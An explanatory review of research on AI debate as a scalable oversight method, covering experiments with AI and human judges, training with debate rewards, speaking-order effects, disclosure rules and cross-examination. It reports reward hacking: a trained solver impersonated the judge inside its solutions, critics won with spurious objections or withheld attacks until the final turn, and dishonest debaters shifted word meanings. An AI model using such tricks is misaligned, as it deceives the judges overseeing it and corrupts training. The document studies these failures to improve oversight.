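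In the open versions, where the model picks its own side, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer to 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. As a lone consultant, it persuaded the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at catching wrong answers but also led it to reject more right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as with consultancy, while weaker judges were less accurate with debate. Debate may still be worth using in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake.

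Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were unused to assessing debates, because developers train models far more to answer questions. They suggest training judges on debates, which they did not try.

### A critic that is better than the judge at finding errors

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used stronger models and harder problems and found larger gains. A proposer either writes a program for a programming contest or solves a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The same model, acting as critic, then reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judge always sees the problem and the solution, and the experiment varied what else it saw:

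- **Answer only:** nothing else.
- **Consultancy:** the proposer's defence of its solution.
- **Answer and critique:** the critic's verdict and reasons.
- **Full debate:** the critique and two rounds of argument from both sides.

The study scores judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for the verdict "wrong" is high only if the judge catches most wrong solutions and most of its "wrong" verdicts are justified. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 score for "right". The choice matters because proposers are usually right. With Claude Opus 4.6 as proposer, a judge that approved everything would be about 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 38 out of 100.

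*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a follow-up from the next month, added difficult mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100 for all eight combinations of task and models.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
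| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
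| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count full debate as a success in five of eight pairings because it significantly beat consultancy on both puzzle pairings, one code pairing and two mathematics pairings. Its plain accuracy was higher than consultancy's by about 11 percentage points on the puzzles, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.

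One of those successes looks doubtful when compared with the answer-only column. On mathematics, gpt-oss scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but slightly lower than when it read the solution alone. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only reversed that effect. Four pairings still did better with debate than with the answer alone, by 5 to 19 points. Simpler judge instructions halved debate's advantage over consultancy on the successful code pairing, mainly because they raised judges' scores under consultancy.

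In the three pairings where debate helped in the May experiments, it did so mostly by exposing wrong solutions. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often.

In the May study, debate succeeded only where the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone is not enough. On the successful pairings, judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. On the failed code pairings, adding a critic made the judge do less of its own work. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. The two conditions always held or failed together across the five pairings, so it is unclear from this experiment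 which one matters more.

Even the good judges may have relied mostly on the critic's verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who read the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, whose score they would have matched by copying its verdicts. For three of the eight combinations, Elasky and colleagues separated the cases where the critic was right from those where it was wrong. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is natural, since critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though it had been instructed to verify the solution itself. The high rates of checking in the May study don't rule this out, because they cover only correct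 verdicts.

Later rounds of argument made little difference to the outcome. In the three successful pairings in the May study, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttal rounds in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that one round of debate worked as well as three.

One reader of the follow-up objected that this is not really adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree and neither side has trained to win. The results therefore show that an honest second opinion from a stronger model can help a weaker one. They are much weaker evidence about a critic that benefits from misleading the judge.

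### People and AI models as judges of the same debates

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported that debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned US policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the true statement, the policy restricted an existing market; in the false one, it only supported exploratory research. People who believe supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept the false statement. About half the judges started with a false general belief of this kind.

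Each person chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no documents, so nothing was hidden from the judge, but they knew much more about the subjects than the participants did. The 507 participants were divided among five conditions, including consultancy and several versions of debate. AI judges read the same debates, and some of these judges were instructed to hold a true or false general belief.

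The table gives the main results for people and for AI judges that had no such instructions.

| Judge | Protocol | Accuracy before and after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 0.068 |
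| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% → 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is less dramatic than it looks. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. This group started below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started at about that level. People who guessed again would have moved back towards 50%, so part of the rise may not be due to debate. The two groups' final accuracies are also close enough that chance could explain the difference.

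Results from two other groups support the finding. These groups read a debate, then discussed the question with other people or with AI models. Before the discussion, reading the debate had raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither increase was statistically significant, but accuracy across all three groups combined rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of around 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16.

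Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts from their training. When they weren't instructed to hold a belief, all but the small open models started with accuracies of around 85% or more. The judges therefore had little to gain from debate and could still be talked out of a right answer. The researchers also suspect that debate needs a moderate gap in ability between judge and debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and the small open models may be too weak to assess the arguments.

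Giving the AI judges a false belief lowered their starting accuracy but did not reliably make debate more useful. Across the groups with true and false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view unless the debate gave them good reason to change their minds. A model that kept its false belief may only have been answering from that point of view as instructed.

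The study is also limited because its questions test knowledge of particular facts and need little reasoning, and no subject experts checked the statements. People differ from language models in many ways besides ability, so comparing the two cannot show how large a gap in ability is best.

### What changes when debate supplies the training reward

In the experiments described so far, no debater had learned from the judge's decisions. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in 2024, which made their judge more accurate, while training consultants did not. However, their judge could not read the story. Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in their 2026 training runs, in which one model solved mathematics problems as Alice and criticised the solutions as Bob.

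The model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, Alice trained against the same judge without a critic. In the other, Alice was rewarded based on whether its answer was correct, which shows roughly what a perfect judge would achieve.

Without a critic, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The 2-point difference comes from four training runs with debate and three without. It matters less than accuracy holding up after the peak, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

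Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Showing the judge two of Alice's solutions side by side and asking it to pick the better one made the problem worse. Two solutions by the same model may share a mistake or use the same trick, whereas the side-by-side consultants that worked well for Arnesen and colleagues had to defend different answers.

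Bob was not an honest critic either. In some runs it had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. Late in training, it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues describe it using bold type and capital letters to announce a catastrophic flaw. They mostly don't mind this behavior, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. But in the early runs without word limits on Bob, Alice's accuracy collapsed.

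Kenton and colleagues report that a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems had less encouraging results. Training with debate again made the proposer more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. They think the other researchers cut their model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words, because it could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn about both solving the problems and criticising solutions.

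A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge approves 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, so being right raises the proposer's chance of approval by 50 percentage points. If the proposer learns tricks that get 85% of wrong solutions approved, that advantage shrinks to 5 points, and the proposer has little reason to solve problems properly. Suppose instead that the critic learns tricks that make the judge harsher, so that it approves only 50% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If half of all solutions are right, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 75% to 70%, but being right still raises the proposer's chance of approval by 40 points.

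Experiments with untrained debaters can be a poor guide to training. They measure how often the judge is right about a fixed set of arguments, but the aim of training is a model that gives better answers. They also test the judge before the debaters have learned its weaknesses. A judge that does well without a critic at the start of training may be useless after thousands of rounds with a model that is rewarded for fooling it. Much of a critic's value is in slowing that decline.

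A second round of argument may also help more when the judge is weaker. When Kenton and colleagues trained with their normal judge, adding a reply from Alice after Bob's critique made no difference. They then repeated the training with a weakened judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The extra reply kept this judge accurate for longer and brought Alice's own accuracy close to what it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

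Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried in 2026 to get some of this information without the expense of training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side submitted the one of several attempts that did best with the judge. On one set of programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques had almost no further effect.

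That last result seems to conflict with the training experiments, in which Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. Unlike selecting among ready-made solutions, training can teach a model a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main experiments and notes that its method might miss small benefits from a better critic.

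### Missing facts or better reasoning

Several results suggest that debate helps mainly by giving the judge missing facts. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly outperformed the unaided judge only on tasks with a hidden text, which were also the tasks where the debaters' skill mattered. Carro and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, even though their debaters had no private documents. Most people do not know the history of supersonic aviation, so for them the debaters' knowledge worked much like a hidden text. AI judges that already knew the facts gained less.

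The puzzle and programming results are hard to explain this way. The judge had the whole problem and the solution, so the critic had no private information to pass on, yet a critique still raised the judge's score by up to 19 points over reading the solution alone. The training results point in the same direction, because the judge started with everything it needed to check a mathematical solution.

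But the judge may have scored higher by deferring to a stronger model rather than by reasoning better. Deferring works as long as the critic is honest and usually right. The low recall when critics were wrong suggests that the judge often deferred. To measure how much the arguments contribute, an experimenter could show some judges the critic's verdict without its reasons and see whether they do worse.

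The most plausible explanation combines the two. The critic supplies a fact that was available all along, and the judge needs enough skill to confirm it. In a programming problem, for example, the critic might name an input on which the program fails. The judge could in principle have found that input, but only by searching a huge number of possibilities, whereas checking it takes a few lines of working. This would explain why debate fails with the weakest judges, who cannot do the checking, and why it adds little when the judge is as good as the critic at finding errors. It also fits the 2024 logic debates, in which the honest side often named the flaw and the judge could not follow.

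For a single decision, a designer should first measure how well the judge does alone, and add a critic only if it finds errors that the judge misses but can confirm once they are pointed out. One critique is likely to provide most of the benefit. In training, however, a critic can be worth having even if it starts out no better than the judge. At the start of Kenton and colleagues' runs in 2026, the model that played Bob was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems.

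## Deciding when, and how much, each side may disclose

In the 2026 training runs, the critic read the finished solution before writing, and in the basic version of the game the solver could not reply. Kenton and colleagues think this order gave a clear advantage to the critic, because the critic could fit its attack to the solution, while the solver had to write something that would withstand any attack. A designer can change the order of speeches, restrict what debaters add late, and limit how much they say.

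### Simultaneous and sequential turns

Debaters can write each round's speeches simultaneously, without seeing each other's, or sequentially, with the second debater reading the first's speech before answering. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that sequential turns may favour the second speaker, who can rebut the first speaker's final speech and then give a final speech that the first speaker can't rebut. Over three rounds, the second speaker answers three speeches and the first speaker only two.

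Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a bridge is safe. Both have read a 300-page inspection report, and the judge has not. Page 212 records severe corrosion in a beam, and page 240 records that engineers later replaced it. Alice correctly argues that the bridge is safe. If Bob quotes page 212 in the first speech, Alice can reply with page 240. If Bob saves page 212 for the final speech, the judge hears about the corrosion but not the replacement.

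A debater gains more by delaying a misleading argument than a sound one. A quote that has no good answer is about as effective in the first speech as in the last, so a debater with solid evidence usually has little reason to hold it back. It may still do so if its opponent would use the extra time to invent an explanation.

AI debaters can learn during training to hold back arguments. In the concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, a critic given a second turn learned to call the solution correct in its first criticism and then denounce it in its last, when the solver could no longer respond.

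When both sides speak simultaneously, neither gets the extra reply that a second speaker would have. Bob can still hold back page 212 until the final speech, because neither side can answer the other's final speech. Alice could mention and explain the corrosion before Bob does, but that would use up some of Alice's limited space.

If each side speaks only once, neither can save anything for a later speech. Anthropic described a format like this in 2023, after its models had struggled to engage with opponents over several rounds. The debaters never saw each other's arguments and tried to rebut the objections they expected. In this format, Alice would have to guess that Bob would cite page 212.

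### Measured effects of speaking order

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared sequential with simultaneous debate. Four AI models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates and each model opened half of them, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if order made no difference. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings.

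Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment could measure who won but not whether the judge became less accurate. Its design also allows another explanation. The opening debater chose which position to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own, and models often picked the position that such a judge would like, but the real judge did not have those views. On an average question, the real judge backed the same position in 86% of the sequential debates. Openers may therefore have chosen positions that the judge was inclined to reject, leaving the easier side to the second speaker. Swapping the opener did not correct for this when both models preferred the same position, because whichever model opened then defended it.

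Older models showed a similar preference when judging debates between people. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, selected 1,300 online debates so that speaking last was unrelated to winning the audience's vote. GPT-3.5 chose the side supporting the motion 61% of the time when that side spoke last and 33% when it spoke first. In a larger, unbalanced set, predicting that the last speaker would win matched the audience's vote 68% of the time. Human audiences may share the bias, or last speakers may argue better because they have seen everything the other side said.

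Other experiments find effects in different directions, or hardly any:

- *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the order of the parties in legal disputes and found a significant positional bias in eight AI judges.
- In *When Order Matters* (2026), where three models discuss a question and then vote on the answer, the bias favours the first speaker.
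- In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), two agents debated whether a document was relevant to a search. Changing who opened altered only 22 of 676 labels, but these were all cases in which the agents reached a consensus, so order had little room to matter.

Speaking first was also an advantage in the largest experiment with people, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. The sides alternated for six speeches, and neither could introduce new evidence in the last two. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

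That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment used only four stories, and the true side spoke first in every debate about two of them and second in every debate about the other two. Accuracy varied from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

A designer should therefore test whether the order of speeches affects the judge that will be used. This is easy when turns are simultaneous, because the judge can read the same speeches in either order. When turns are sequential, swapping the speeches would put replies before the speeches they answer. Kenton and colleagues tried both reading orders in 2024 and found no significant change in average accuracy. However, an average can hide a bias, since favouring the second speech helps the honest side in one order and hurts it in the other. Counting how often the verdict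 changes when the order is swapped is more informative.

Some changes are just noise. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) considers a judge that has a stable favourite and picks it with probability *p* at each reading. Its two verdicts will differ with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than 50%. A judge that changes its verdict more often than that must be responding to position. One of the four AI judges in the study, Gemma, picked a different winner in 78.8% of cases when two responses changed places. That is what one would expect from a judge that chooses the first response about 88% of the time.

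### Rules from competitive debate

One proposal is to borrow rules from competitive debate, where debaters have long had to deal with opponents who save arguments for the end. The usual model is policy debate, an American school and university format in which two teams argue for and against a proposition. A high-school round has four eight-minute "constructive" speeches, which build each side's case, followed by four five-minute rebuttals. Speakers cannot introduce new arguments in the rebuttals, and judges are supposed to ignore any that appear.

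The side supporting the proposition has to prove it, and in return speaks first and last. To make this possible, the speaking order reverses before the rebuttals, so the opposing side gives two speeches in a row with only a few minutes of questions between them. The supporting side then has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of argument.

Many American debate teams disclose their cases before a debate, by posting arguments they have already used or telling opponents what they plan to present. Opponents can then prepare an answer instead of improvising one. In an AI debate, each side could file its opening case early, as well as exchanging evidence, but this would also give a dishonest debater more time to prepare.

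AI researchers already use some of these rules. Under the instructions for debaters in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), unanswered arguments count as conceded, and a final speech gets less credit for responding to points from early in the debate.

Some evidence supports giving the last word to the side that must prove its case. Arcadia Alignment let the proposer answer the critic, then selected the solutions the judge rated highest. Compared with stopping after the critique, allowing this reply made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles. On formal mathematical proofs, it made them less accurate, even though the judge approved more of them.

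A ban on new evidence is easier to enforce than a ban on new arguments. Software can check whether a quote has appeared before, but someone has to decide whether a sentence is a new argument or a reply to an old one. A ban that is too strict also protects lies. If Bob first mentions page 212 just before the ban takes effect, Alice must still be able to quote page 240 to rebut him.

Former competitive debaters who now work on AI debate doubt that researchers can learn much more from human formats. They think these formats mainly show what goes wrong when people compete hard under fixed rules. Policy debaters, for example, speak at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. Other debaters misuse fashionable phrases because judges reward them, and in the most competitive formats the two sides often do not debate the announced topic. Special roles and rules also make a debate harder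 to analyse mathematically, and may weaken training in which one model plays both sides.

A more basic objection to making each side present its whole case at the start is that the debaters can no longer explore only the branch in dispute. Debate can then settle only problems in the complexity class MA, in which a judge who can use randomness quickly checks a complete written proof. The original game can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most complexity theorists believe is much larger.

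A milder rule avoids this problem by allowing a new argument only if it directly answers something the opponent has just said. Barnes and colleagues also described a rule that lets either side add a round to the debate by giving up a little of its reward. If both want another round, chance decides which side gives up the reward. Alice would gladly do so to mention page 240, so Bob would gain little by waiting.

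### Limits on length

Without a length limit, a debater can win by writing more. In the detective study, Liu and colleagues made one side's speeches much longer and added an extra supporting reason. Judgments moved towards that side by 11 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052, before correcting for multiple tests). They had kept only edited debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary padding might have a smaller effect.

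In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on criticisms and replies, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The original solution and both players' private reasoning were exempt. The limits stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge, but a subtle flaw can take more than 150 words to explain, which the researchers consider a real drawback.

### Equal exposure and unequal speech

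When space is limited, someone has to decide how to divide it. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study an institution that cannot force anyone to disclose evidence but can decide how prominently to display what each side releases. In their example, a panel publishes studies of a policy's effect. The studies belong to two organisations, one that wants the effect to look large and one that wants it to look small. Each can withhold its results but cannot alter them.

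Before anyone knows the results, the panel gives one organisation a share *r* of the total exposure and the other 1 − *r*. Every study has its own slot with a fixed weight. If the owner withholds a study, its slot stays empty and its weight is lost. Readers take a weighted average of the studies they see and a default value with very little weight, and they draw no conclusions from the empty slots.

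A result above the current average raises it, and a result below lowers it. The organisation that wants a high number therefore releases everything above the average and withholds the rest, while its opponent does the reverse. Cao and Sun prove that every equilibrium gives the same average, whatever results the two sides hold. With many studies, it settles at the value *c* where the two sides pull equally hard:

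*r* E[(*X*₁ − *c*)⁺] = (1 − *r*) E[(*c* − *X*₂)⁺].

*X*₁ is a typical result held by the organisation that wants a high number, and *X*₂ is one held by its opponent. The plus sign means negative values count as zero.

The main result is that equal exposure to both organisations leads readers to the truth if both draw on the same kind of evidence, even though both hide evidence and readers are naive about it. On average, results in any population lie as far above the mean as below it, so the organisations' opposing influences on readers balance at the mean.

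In Cao and Sun's example, one study in five gives a result of 9 and the rest give 4, so the true mean is 5. Suppose each organisation has 100 studies and half the exposure. One releases its 20 or so nines, and the other releases its 80 or so fours. The average of the released results is about (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5, the true mean.

If one side has 20 studies, all nines, and the other has 80, all fours, the nines should have less influence because there are fewer of them. An organiser might think the unequal display was unfair, but showing equal numbers of each would raise the average from 5 to 6.5. The average would also rise to 6.5 if an organisation could move the weight of its empty slots to the studies it does release, because the nines would then get half of all the exposure. Letting empty slots expire prevents this and preserves the information that nines are rarer.

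Equal exposure can be wrong when the two sides have different kinds of evidence. The correct share for the side that wants a high number is

*r* = Γ₂/(Γ₁ + Γ₂),

where Γ₁ and Γ₂ measure how far each side's favourable results lie from the truth, averaged over all its studies. If that side's studies were instead split evenly between 0 and 10, the mean would still be 5, but Γ₁ would be 2.5 while Γ₂ stayed at 0.8. It should then get only about 24% of the exposure. In practice the panel has to choose the share before it knows the truth, and no single share may suit every possibility.

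Even the right share does not fully make up for what the two sides withhold. In the original example, Cao and Sun's formula implies that the average has 36% more variance than with full disclosure, so readers need about 36% more studies for the same precision.

Ordinary word limits in a debate resemble the version of the model with transferable weight, because a debater with one successful test and nine failures can use all its words on the success. To apply the model, an operator would register each test in advance, reserve a place for its result and leave that place visibly empty if the debater withheld it. If the operator could read the results, it would do better to show them all, so the method is mainly useful when debaters control private evidence. It matters less when both sides have the same sources, because either can supply what the other leaves out. Unlike a debate, the model has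 no rebuttals, and its readers estimate a number instead of choosing between two answers.

### A schedule for three rounds

The schedule below suits a question on which each side can state its main case in a few hundred words. Both sides have the same word limit in each round, and unused words expire so neither side can save them for the end.

| Step | What each debater sees when writing | What the judge sees | Withholding it blocks |
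|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The question, both answers, and both sides' sources and test results | The question and both answers | Keeping a document from the opponent |
| Round 1: cases | The exchanged material, but not the opponent's case | Both cases, once both are in | Waiting to see the opponent's case before committing to one |
| Round 2: replies | Both cases | Both replies, once both are in | Leaving an awkward point until nobody has time to discuss it |
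| Round 3: closings | Both cases and both replies | Both closings, after a check for forbidden material | Saving the best point for last |

In round 1, each side must give all its main reasons. In round 2, each side must answer the opponent's case, and the judge treats any reason it doesn't answer as conceded. In round 3, each side may answer only what the opponent said in round 2. Both sides may add new quotes in the last two rounds if the quotes directly answer a specific claim. Software can find the new quotes, and a person or model other than the judge can remove those that don't meet this condition.

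In the bridge debate, Bob must raise the corrosion in round 1, and Alice quotes page 240 in round 2. If Bob waits and presents page 212 as a reply to Alice's case, Alice can still quote page 240 in its closing. But Bob could quote a line in its own closing suggesting that the engineers replaced a different beam, and Alice could not reply. The judge can read the sentences around that quote, and if they don't settle the matter, the operator can let Alice buy one more reply.

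## Cross-examining separate copies of a debater

Word limits leave debaters little room to define their terms, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by changing what a word means from one speech to the next. Cross-examination makes that harder, because the copies answering questions have not seen the later argument.

### How dishonest debaters escaped

Barnes and colleagues devised the method in 2019, after running debates between people on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges who found the physics confusing to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

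Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. The team therefore made each debater support its answer with two to four short claims. The opponent objected to some of these, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. This continued until the judge had only a narrow point to decide.

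The new structure made ambiguity the main problem. A whole argument could have only 250 characters, which is often too few to say exactly what a physics term means. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading, X is true but does not imply Y. On another, X implies Y but is false. The debater adopts the first reading if the opponent disputes that X is true, and the second if the opponent disputes that X implies Y.

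In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub, a dishonest debater wrote that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total amount of displaced water need not increase. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but no increase occurs. An honest debater could try to explain that the meaning had shifted, but this used up scarce space and judges did not reliably follow it. Judges could not simply penalise ambiguity, because the honest debater also had to write short, imprecise claims.

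### What does "between 5 and 10" mean?

The team used prime numbers to show how cross-examination helps. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The dishonest debater says that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and that there are two primes "between 5 and 10".

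If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice, so the two claims do not add up to five primes. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second claim is false because only 7 qualifies. The dishonest debater would like to see which part the opponent attacks before settling on a meaning.

Before attacking either claim, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using only the symbols <, > and =. The copy dates from the moment the opponent wrote the claim, so it does not know which claim the honest debater will attack. It answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then attacks the second claim and quotes this definition to the judge. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

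Questions and answers can each have up to 200 characters. A debater can put the same question to about ten fresh copies and choose which answer to show the judge. If each copy picked one of the two meanings at random, the chance of ten identical answers would be about 0.2%, so a dishonest debater has to settle on a meaning in advance. Its copies can still tell a consistent lie, but the honest debater then knows which part of the argument is false.

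Letting the questioner choose which answers to show the judge creates a risk for honest debaters. If an honest debater misstates its meaning 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten copies will do so, and the questioner can show the judge only that answer. Showing the judge all ten answers would largely solve the problem.

A dishonest copy may also refuse to commit to an answer, for instance by objecting to how the opponent framed the question. Barnes and colleagues hope the honest side can rephrase the question and then show the judge the evasive replies. A debater that will not say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on that claim later.

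### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round they asked about. The opponent confirms what they meant, and the debate restarts from there. This makes the opponent commit to a definition, but it relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back to avoid a decision.

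The second version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can write notes that explain what they mean and are hidden from the judge. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed an answer to suit the later argument, she can challenge it. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team.

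The researchers had not tried the team version, and readers of their account soon found problems:

- A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always make a challenge.
- A challenge lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, which may be useful to the team for other reasons.
- If a debate allows only one challenge, the dishonest team can use it early so that the honest team cannot.

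One reader suggested restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions, with Alice winning if Bob and his partner disagree. But Bob's team could agree to always say "yes", and Alice could ask something so obscure that even honest partners would answer differently. Randomly reversing the question's wording for one of them would deal with the first problem but not the second. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a later version without guessing. The partner, who has seen only the debate up to the original statement, answers the questions, so debaters have a good reason to leave clear notes.

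Cross-examining an AI debater is much simpler. Whenever the debater makes a statement, the operator saves the conversation and the debater's private notes, then runs a copy of the model from that point to answer a question. The operator must make sure nothing from later in the debate reaches the copy, for example through a shared memory file.

### How visibility and memory change what a judge can settle

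Complexity theory gives another reason to expect cross-examination to help. In the original version of debate, an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE but nothing harder, because everything relevant has to fit into a transcript the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation with an enormous number of steps, where even the machine's state at one moment is too long to write down. A dishonest debater gives vague descriptions of the state at the start, in the middle and at the end. At least one half of the computation must contain an error, but the description of the middle state may be vague enough to fit the first half on one reading and the second half on another.

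Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask copies of the dishonest debater for individual digits of the computation's middle state. The copies know nothing about the later debate, so if they answer consistently, it is as if the dishonest debater had written out the entire state in advance. The honest debater can tell which half of the computation contains an error and ask about the middle of that half. For a computation of a trillion steps, 40 halvings narrow the error to a single step, which the judge can check.

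Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP.

The argument assumes that the honest debater can predict how its opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the two debaters copies of each other. One reader objected that equally able debaters can still think about different things, since each may concentrate on its own case. The reply was that the debaters should share activations as well as weights, as if someone were consulting a single model twice. Sharing activations would disclose much more to each side than exchanging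 sources and speeches.

Theorists had already studied how hidden information and forgetting affect such games. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) consider two players with unlimited computing power and an efficient judge. One player argues that the answer to a question is "yes" and the other argues "no". The judge passes messages between them and can hide some of what each player does from the other. Players can have perfect recall, which means they remember everything they have done and been told, or imperfect recall, which means they may have to act without knowing what happened earlier.

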